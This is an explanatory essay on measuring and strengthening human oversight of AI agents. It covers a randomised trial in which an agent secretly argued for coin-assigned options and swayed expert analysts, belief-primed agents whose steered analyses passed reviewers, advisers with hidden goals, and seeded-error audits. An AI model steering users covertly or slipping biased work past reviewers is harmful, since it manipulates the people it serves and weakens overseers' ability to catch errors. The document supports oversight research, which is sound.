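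There is some evidence that people adjust their effort to how reliable the AI seems. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This supports the model's basic assumption about behaviour but doesn't test the predicted rise in pay.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to pay a bonus for catching seeded errors, whose frequency the employer controls. If 2% of outputs contained a seeded error and each catch earned $25, a check would earn the supervisor 50 cents on average, however reliable the agent became, provided the supervisor couldn't recognise the seeded errors without checking.

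## Measuring deference when more than one answer is defensible

Paying supervisors to catch seeded errors works only if someone knows which outputs are wrong, and many decisions made with an agent have no single correct answer. An analyst who wants to know whether an advisory service made farms more productive can measure crops per hectare or crops per dollar of costs, and competent colleagues would accept either. If the agent suggests the first and the analyst agrees, the agent may in effect have made the decision, even though nobody missed an error.

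A challenge rate can't detect this because it is the share of misleading outputs that supervisors challenge, and here no outputs are misleading. Measures of appropriate reliance, like those applied to Clara's contracts, also require a right answer. Researchers can instead measure deference, which means adopting the agent's position because the agent holds it.

How often people agree with the agent is not enough to measure deference. If 90% of analysts would measure crops per hectare anyway, and the agent always recommends it, they will agree with the agent about 90% of the time even if it has no influence on them.

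### Letting a coin choose what the agent favours

The solution is to choose the agent's preference at random. A coin knows nothing about the analyst or the data, so if people tend to choose whatever the coin made the agent favour, the agent must have influenced them. Suppose 200 analysts each choose between options A and B, with these invented results:

| | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent favoured A (100 analysts) | 80 | 20 |
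| Agent favoured B (100 analysts) | 30 | 70 |

The agent's effect is the difference between the two groups in the share choosing A, 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points. Option A was somewhat more popular overall, but that doesn't distort the result because the coin flip gives both groups a similar mix of people who like A.

The effect also determines how often people agree with the agent. Let a be the share who choose A when the agent favours A, and b the share who choose A when it favours B. In the first group, a agree with the agent, and in the second, 1 − b do. If the groups are the same size,

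agreement = [a + (1 − b)] / 2 = (1 + effect) / 2

An effect of 50 points gives 75% agreement, which matches the table (150 of 200). An agent with no influence would still get 50% agreement.

### A trial with professional analysts

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this design in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Anthropic published it in October 2026. Participants spent about an hour using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all its farms or end it, and had said that the service should raise productivity by about 3–4%.

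Each participant faced four analytical decisions and then had to make a recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their productivity directly and adjust for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
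| Weighting | Count every farm equally | Count farms in proportion to their production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Both options in each row are defensible. For instance, counting farms equally shows the service's effect on the average member, while weighting by production shows its effect on the cooperative's total harvest.

A separate coin flip for each participant and decision set which option the agent would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, reports that hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to abandon it if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

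On the four analytical decisions, the agent's preference shifted people's choices by 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). By the formula above, that corresponds to 86% agreement, the other main figure the researchers report.

The headline of 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 86% as the share of key decisions that the AI controlled, which is too high. Fifty people made four decisions each, for a total of 200. If nobody went against the agent to be contrary, the coin flip determined about 144 of them (72%). In the other 56, people would have chosen the same option however the coin had landed, and they agreed with the agent by chance in about half of those. Adding those 28 to the 144 gives 172, or 86%.

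#### When the researchers registered their plan

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick reports. Researchers register plans so that they don't choose, perhaps unconsciously, the analysis that gives the most striking result. Early data could in principle have influenced this plan. That is a minor worry for the main result, since no reasonable choice of statistical test would produce a 72-point effect if there were no real effect. It would matter more for borderline results, but the researchers report those in this trial as not significant.

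### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent's preference about the recommendation had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). That p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 35 points, so a substantial effect is still possible. The estimated effect on whether people's recommendations contradicted their own estimates was 23 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.110).

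Converting the 17 points into an agreement rate would be a mistake. According to 新智元, participants could also recommend a one-year trial of the service, and the formula assumes only two options. With a third, people who reject A haven't necessarily chosen B, so

agreement = (1 + effect − share choosing the third option when the agent favours B) / 2

If that share were 20%, a 17-point effect would produce 48.5% agreement. Someone expecting 50% by chance would conclude that the agent had no influence.

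The effect was probably smaller partly because the analysis had already limited what the analyst could reasonably recommend. An analyst who has estimated a 6% gain has little reason to recommend ending a service that needed to achieve 3–4%, whatever the agent favours. But the agent helped to choose the methods that produced the 6% estimate. 新智元 notes that each of the four choices of method could move the estimate by several percentage points, so a single one could move it across the board's threshold.

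Herdağdelen and colleagues looked for this indirect route in an exploratory analysis. Among participants who recommended either rolling out or discontinuing the service, the agent's four analytical preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The strength of the 82% result depends on how the prediction rule was made. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so there were only about three people per combination. If the rule was to predict the majority recommendation in each combination, and it was scored on the same people, it would be right about 76% of the time even if the preferences had no effect. Chance couldn't inflate the score in this way if the rule was based on calculating in advance which side of the threshold each combination would fall on. Either way, a bigger trial could test the indirect route directly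 by comparing the final recommendations of people whose agents favoured different analytical options.

### People who had already taken a side

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Many participants probably had no view yet, so the agent may have supplied an initial opinion more often than it changed an existing one. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgments towards it. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

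But having already taken a side gave participants only limited protection, as they switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other side. People also change their minds for other reasons, such as an unexpected pattern in the data, so the researchers compared this rate with how often participants switched when the agent agreed with them. Disagreement from the agent raised switching by 53 percentage points (p < 0.001), which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed.

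The comparison is fair because the coin flip determined whether the agent would agree. But it probably rests on few decisions. If the agent spoke first in 77% of the 200, participants took a side first in at most 46, and the agent would have opposed them in about half of those. The effect is clearly large, but 60% is a rough figure.

Research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The trial had 50 participants, so it may have been too small to detect moderate differences between groups. Nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. All the participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and an agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure productivity.

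The trial also had no group that heard the same arguments from a human colleague, so it doesn't show that people defer to machines in particular. The Greek teachers' marks suggest that a colleague might have had much of the same effect.

### Why asking people is not enough

Afterwards, participants accurately recalled most of their decisions. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. (This figure is unrelated to the 77% of decisions in which the agent spoke first.) Nobody suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's preferences. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

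We can't fairly conclude that 85% of participants concealed the agent's role or were unaware of it. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason, such as that the cooperative can't get more land, and the reason is no worse because an agent suggested it. The ownership rating is also less damning than it looks, because it was about the recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was small, rather than the analytical decisions, where it was large.

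Even a perfectly honest participant can't reliably report how much the agent influenced their decision. They can remember the argument that convinced them, but they don't know whether they would have chosen differently if the coin flip had given them an equally good argument for the other option. The researchers can estimate the agent's influence by comparing participants who heard opposite arguments.

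Experts may also be more reluctant than novices to acknowledge an influence on their judgment. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices shown to estate agents and students who were valuing a house. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this influence, while most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

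Asking users whether the AI was helpful doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, and two of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. In the financial decisions, these two shifted preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 87% of participants still called one of them helpful in those decisions, and 79% called the other helpful. Each decision in the experiment had a best answer, so the researchers could tell that the influence was harmful. When there is no best answer, a user's satisfaction is even weaker evidence that the agent left the decision to them.

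Records of the conversation are more reliable than memory, but they can miss influence too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. Users were credited with about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take. This is useful for describing how people divide work with agents. But an analyst who types "let's use yield per hectare" after the agent has argued for it could be credited with the decision, even though the coin toss determined it.

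The randomised measure gives only an average, so it can't identify which individuals deferred. A participant whom the agent didn't influence at all would have a one in 16 chance of matching its preference on all four decisions. Among 50 such people, about three would appear to have deferred every time. To assess one supervisor, an employer would need many more decisions from that person, with the agent's preference chosen at random for each.

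### Is this kind of deference a mistake?

There is a good case that the analysts behaved sensibly. Both options were defensible, so choosing the agent's was not an error in the ordinary sense. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along with the agent, and being persuaded by an honest argument is a normal part of working with colleagues. An analyst might also spend an hour better by checking the code than by comparing two sound methods.

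Working with the agent may also have improved the parts of the analysis that had right answers. Eleven other people completed the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of those by participants who used the agent. It also reports a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. The eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they worked. But if the agent does prevent that many serious errors, an analyst has some reason to trust its choices where more than one answer is defensible, too.

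One argument against deferring to the agent is that its preference contained no information. It makes sense to trust a knowledgeable colleague's choice because the colleague has reasons for preferring it, but a coin flip chose this agent's position and the agent then found reasons to support it. Participants who heard a strong argument for one side and never asked for the other had no way to notice this. The choice may also have mattered even if both options were equally defensible, since they could lead to opposite recommendations for the same farms. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, says that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on judgment calls that its author barely considered.

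A real agent's preferences may be well founded, but if many people use the same agent, they become a bigger problem than randomly assigned ones. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose 100 teams working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. About six would then choose any particular combination. If they all used an agent that favoured the same combination, and it influenced them as much as in the trial, about 55 would choose that combination (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55). Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, although it came largely from the agent. However, the agent in the trial was explicitly instructed to argue for a side, and one with only a habitual preference might sway people less.

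Whether deference is acceptable depends on the supervisor's job. Accepting the agent's choice between two competent methods is fine if the job is to ensure that the analysis is competent. But if the board wants an independent judgment, as the analyst's signature suggests, an effect of 72 points means it mostly isn't getting one.

### Whether a later reviewer would notice

Having a second expert review the finished report is one possible safeguard. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, July 2026) tested whether giving agents opposing beliefs is enough to make them draw different conclusions from the same data, and had reviewers look for major errors in the analyses. The agents worked without human supervisors.

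The agents analysed four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received one stating the opposing belief. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results and often reached opposite conclusions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

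The agents' notes help explain how this happened. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. When two agents then got similar negative estimates, the one with anti-immigration beliefs took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them. Either response can be reasonable, but each agent was more likely to keep looking when the result went against its beliefs. The gap widened further when the agents finally chose which model to report.

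An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and passed the two sides at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They read summaries about as detailed as a published paper, and did not know that agents had done the work or what the agents believed. At least two of the three reviewers found no major error in 31 of the 40 analyses (78%).

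Miao and colleagues conclude that most of the analyses were methodologically sound. The 78% pass rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the expert reviewers disagreed so much. On average, they passed 69% of the analyses they read. If every verdict had been a random draw with a 69% chance of a pass, at least two of three reviewers would have passed about 77% of the analyses, almost exactly the actual 78%. The study's agreement score (0.30, where 1 is perfect) implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for random draws. So the reviews hardly distinguish one analysis from another. Perhaps the analyses were about equally good, or perhaps the experts couldn't tell good ones from bad ones by reading a summary. Either way, a reviewer who looks only for errors is unlikely to detect that an agent's beliefs steered the result.

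Miao and colleagues propose comparing each reported result with the results of other defensible analyses. They have agents run many plausible analyses of the same data and calculate the "m-value", the probability that such an analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied this to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%.

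A low m-value for a supervisor's report would show that the result depends on unusual choices, but not whether the supervisor or the agent made them. A high m-value would not show that the supervisor judged independently, because if the agents that generate the comparison tend to make the same choices as the agent that advised the supervisor, a result steered by that agent will look typical.

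## Interventions meant to make supervisors challenge more errors

People have caught more errors after encountering failures in training or seeing how they did on earlier tasks. An employer could also pay supervisors for catching deliberately planted errors. Other interventions change what supervisors see or what they must do before accepting an output. Any of these can seem to work just because supervisors object more often to all outputs, correct ones included.

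### How a higher challenge rate can mislead

Take the weaker supervisor from the earlier example, who challenges 30% of misleading actions and 2% of sound ones, giving a sensitivity (d′) of 1.53. An employer warns this supervisor to be more careful, and the challenge rate doubles to 60%. If the warning made the supervisor more suspicious but no better at telling bad actions from good ones, d′ is still 1.53. The false-challenge rate F then follows from the formula for d′:

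z(F) = z(60%) − 1.53 = 0.25 − 1.53 = −1.28, so F = 10%

A clearer display of the evidence might instead raise the challenge rate to 60% while leaving the false-challenge rate at 2%.

| | Before | After the warning | After the clearer display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| False-challenge rate | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 | 2.31 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.29 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
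| Correct decisions if half the actions are misleading | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Correct decisions if 1% are misleading | 97% | 90% | 98% |

In 1,000 actions of which 10 are misleading, both interventions raise the number of errors caught from three to six. The warning also adds about 80 needless challenges, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 27 times as harmful as a needless challenge.

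Measuring overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because many experiments contain far more errors than real work does. The warning improves accuracy in a test where half the actions are misleading, but the same change in behaviour makes the supervisor's decisions worse when only 1% are.

### Committing to an answer first

Mitchell and colleagues urge developers to build "strategic points of friction" into agents. Such designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first.

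Much of the later work builds on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The 199 participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some conditions, they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, called forcing conditions, they had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

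When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right ingredient 8% of the time. With forcing, they chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing undid only part of the harm from a wrong suggestion.

Overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient was almost the same with and without forcing (57% and 56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%, so the false-challenge rate rose from roughly 28% to 33%. The challenge rate rose more, from 36% to 52%, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it. Forcing made people more suspicious, but it also seems to have made them slightly better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones.

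*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. In the study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer before seeing an AI's, and half saw the AI's answer first. The instructions listed the AI's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers made it fail increasingly often. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

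In the last ten cases, every AI suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equals the challenge rate. Participants who committed to an answer first challenged 52% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. Given the spread of the scores, this gap could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that committing first helped. The initial answers of those who committed first did not become significantly less accurate during the session, so these participants often abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's.

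Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they believed the figure of 96%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. In the first ten cases, participants scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they must also have rejected roughly 10% to 21% of its correct suggestions.

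Other specialists have also abandoned correct answers they had already recorded. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure didn't change how often switching introduced mistakes, although the mistakes seemed larger. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's estimate first, so it doesn't show whether recording an answer first reduced harmful switches.

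Whether forcing works may depend on the task and the person. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

#### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to supervising agents. 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

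Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. These two groups differed statistically significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The questions also made no significant difference to how often people rejected sound outputs. The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore supported only in comparison with the "what if" question.

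The paper's adjusted analysis gives the opposite result: people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate verdict. It also indicates that flawed outputs were easier to judge than sound ones, but the raw results show the reverse, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. People did not find the work significantly more demanding when they had to answer the questions. They considered the "what if" question more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which question worked better.

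### Helping people judge an AI they expect to be right

Supervisors often know that an agent is usually right, and may know less than it does about the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied people in this position in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in this case that the AI has the right answer.

#### Arguments for both answers

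In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and how likely they thought it was to be right. They then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and could revise their answer. All of them received tips for questioning the model, such as asking about each option separately. Before the conversation, half also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

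Each participant answered four questions, and the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of them. Participants spent about seven minutes per question. The conversations raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong (38%). The overall average implies that they were right in about 82% of the other cases. The 38% overstates how often they caught mistakes, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong.

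Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments helped when the model's direct answer was wrong. If the arguments made no difference when the answer was right, the averages imply that they raised accuracy from roughly 30% to 45% when it was wrong.

People objecting to everything doesn't fully explain this result, because Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. But people who read the arguments generally moved less towards the model's answer and gave less accurate probabilities. They seem to have become less sure of the model's correct answers too, though not enough to reject them.

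#### Guided research

The second experiment gave people more time and access to independent evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read a detailed answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of questions they could research to check its answer.

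The lists of suggested questions did not improve accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Those with the lists moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but just as far towards it when it was wrong. This was partly due to the quality of the suggested questions, only about 40% of which subject experts judged likely to help a non-expert.

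Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. A long answer can contain many true claims and still reach a false conclusion. For example, one question was which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both sentences began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", so confirming that translation might make someone trust the AI more without helping them identify the right sentence.

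Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered scores in the main experiment, but it suggests that some people can do better by starting from the evidence than by checking an AI's conclusion.

These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once a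 model can correctly answer everything its supervisor can.

### Explanations and clearer evidence

Explanations can have the opposite effect to a general warning, making people accept more of a model's answers overall. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. An experiment that used only right answers would miss the increased agreement with wrong ones and make the explanations look very effective.

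Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. But when physicians disagreed with the model, their decisions depended heavily on whether at least one of its citations seemed to support its answer.

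| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians kept their right answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |
| Physicians kept their wrong answer when the model was right | 66% | 23% |
| Sensitivity (d′) from these two rates | 0.99 | 0.35 |

When physicians judged that a citation supported the advice, they accepted far more of both good and bad advice and were worse at telling the two apart. The citations may not have caused all of this, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to rate its source as supportive.

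*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which recommendations from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Explanations seem to help when they make an error easy to find. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people in total found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. In the office-chair example, an agent could list each supplier's price and delivery charge next to the relevant line of the quote, so the buyer would quickly see that Birch's $900 delivery charge was missing. A paragraph praising Birch's prices would only make the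 false report more persuasive.

A clearer display doesn't always make supervisors challenge more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record of a web agent's work to highlight the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each. Their 12 participants judged some answers with the new display and others with the standard one. With the new display, accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, and the average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds.

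The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch errors. All of the improvement came from fewer false challenges, as people wrongly rejected two sound answers with the standard display and none with the new one. The new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the standard display. It marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent's reasoning treated it as complete, even if the agent was mistaken.

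### Accountability and bonuses

Making pilots answerable for their decisions had no significant effect on their errors in Mosier and colleagues' experiment, although being answerable could give people a reason to check.

The evidence on bonuses is no more encouraging. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told half the participants that they could earn £6 if an AI became more accurate by imitating their way of questioning the model. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people moved towards the model's answer. The reward was indirect, since it depended on how well an AI could use someone's method.

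In the second experiment, freelancers who joined later could earn $15 for almost every question they answered correctly. Among those without the research lists, accuracy was 74% with or without this bonus. The comparison is weak because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random and the instructions had also changed.

A bonus for right answers also gives people little reason to challenge an AI that is usually right. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without research would have earned the bonus 75% of the time, slightly more often than the people who spent 20 minutes on each question. Paying only for catching seeded errors avoids this, but it could reward people for objecting to everything unless needless challenges carry a penalty.

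### Accuracy reminders and warnings from other AI systems

A second AI system can suggest where supervisors should look for errors, so that they don't have to be suspicious of everything. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial with physicians in Pakistan. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

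Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the colour depended on three AI models' average confidence that the recommendation was right. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

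In a controlled comparison, physicians who saw the reminder and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That score combines three cases with sound recommendations and three with flawed ones. The gain on the flawed cases would be about 15 points if the signals made no difference to the sound cases, and about 20 if they lowered scores on the sound cases by 5 points.

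Half the recommendations were flawed, so physicians could have raised their average score just by doubting all of them more. In a clinic where the AI is rarely wrong, the same doubt could make their diagnoses worse. The coloured signals could also have improved sensitivity, because they gave physicians information about each case that the control group lacked.

Reporting separate scores for sound and flawed recommendations would help distinguish these explanations, as would adding a third group that saw the same number of red, orange and green signals in random order. If that group also improved on flawed cases, the colours probably made physicians more careful in general. Testing the accuracy reminder and the coloured signals in separate groups would show which one mattered.

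A signal that improves decisions may work because people obey it. If so, supervisors may pay less attention to outputs without a warning, as the bookkeeper did with unflagged invoices. Mistakes that both AI systems miss would be especially likely to get through. In the physician trial, one of the three models that rated the recommendations was GPT-5.1, which may have been prone to some of the same errors as ChatGPT.

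False warnings are another drawback. Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs are misleading, and a second AI flags 90% of those but also 5% of the sound ones. In 1,000 outputs, it would flag nine misleading ones and about 50 sound ones, so only 15% of its warnings would be justified. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, like that of Anthropic's automated check, about 69% would be justified.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers and found that giving them a detailed account of how another AI had reached its answer could make them reject more correct work. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced these false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. The paper recommends using work known to be good to measure an overseer's false-alarm rate and its criterion, meaning how readily it objects, because an overseer that objects too often sends correct work back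 to the people whose workload it was supposed to reduce.

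## Measuring complacency in real workplaces

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many misleading outputs get past a supervisor, so an organisation can't calculate a challenge rate from its normal records. Airports had this problem long before AI agents. Real bombs almost never turn up in passengers' bags, so many airports add fake ones to test whether security officers would spot a real one.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

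The method, threat image projection, works like this:

1. A security officer (a "screener") logs in at an X-ray machine and examines passengers' bags, usually for about 20 minutes at a time.
2. On a small share of bags, typically 1% to 4%, the system adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the image of the real bag.
3. The screener presses a button if anything looks suspicious.
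4. The system immediately shows whether the bag contained a fake. If it did, the fake disappears and the screener examines the real bag again. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag further.
5. The system records each fake as detected or missed. The screener's score is the share detected, which is a challenge rate for seeded errors.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined almost 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose score on the fake items was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

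The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they exaggerate how many real threats screeners would catch. Screeners detected a larger share of the fakes than of the real items in covert tests, though this gap also depends on how hard the auditors made those tests. The two detection rates may not be linked everywhere, either. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

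It also takes many fakes to tell screeners apart. In the first six months, a screener had to see 93 fakes for the score to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. A score based on 20 fakes would have a reliability of only about 0.33, by the formula from Peh and colleagues given earlier. In the last six months, when most scores were bunched near the top, it took 189 fakes to reach 0.7 and would have taken 728 to reach 0.9, more than any screener saw.

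This matters because the EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for such decisions.

#### Fakes that people recognise

Screeners have reported detecting some fake threats because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from a large airport to find out how much this inflates scores. In about one image in six, the fake lay at an odd angle to everything around it. These fakes were easier to spot, but the researchers estimate that without such flaws, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

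Easy bags distorted the scores much more. Leaving out the bags with little in them lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, and a real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Similarly, when a manager seeds errors in an agent's work, putting most of them in short, simple outputs could distort the detection rate more than clumsy wording that gives them away.

People may also come to recognise individual fakes. The average score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners became more skilled or because they remembered the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

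The airport also had no usable false-challenge rate. Its system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were for things like oversized bottles of liquid, so they weren't mistakes. An organisation that seeds errors in an agent's work can avoid this problem by having someone check a sample of the outputs that supervisors challenged.

### Seeding errors in an agent's work

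In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney proposes something similar for companies that use AI agents. A company would periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an output, since high confidence combined with low accuracy would be a sign of complacency.

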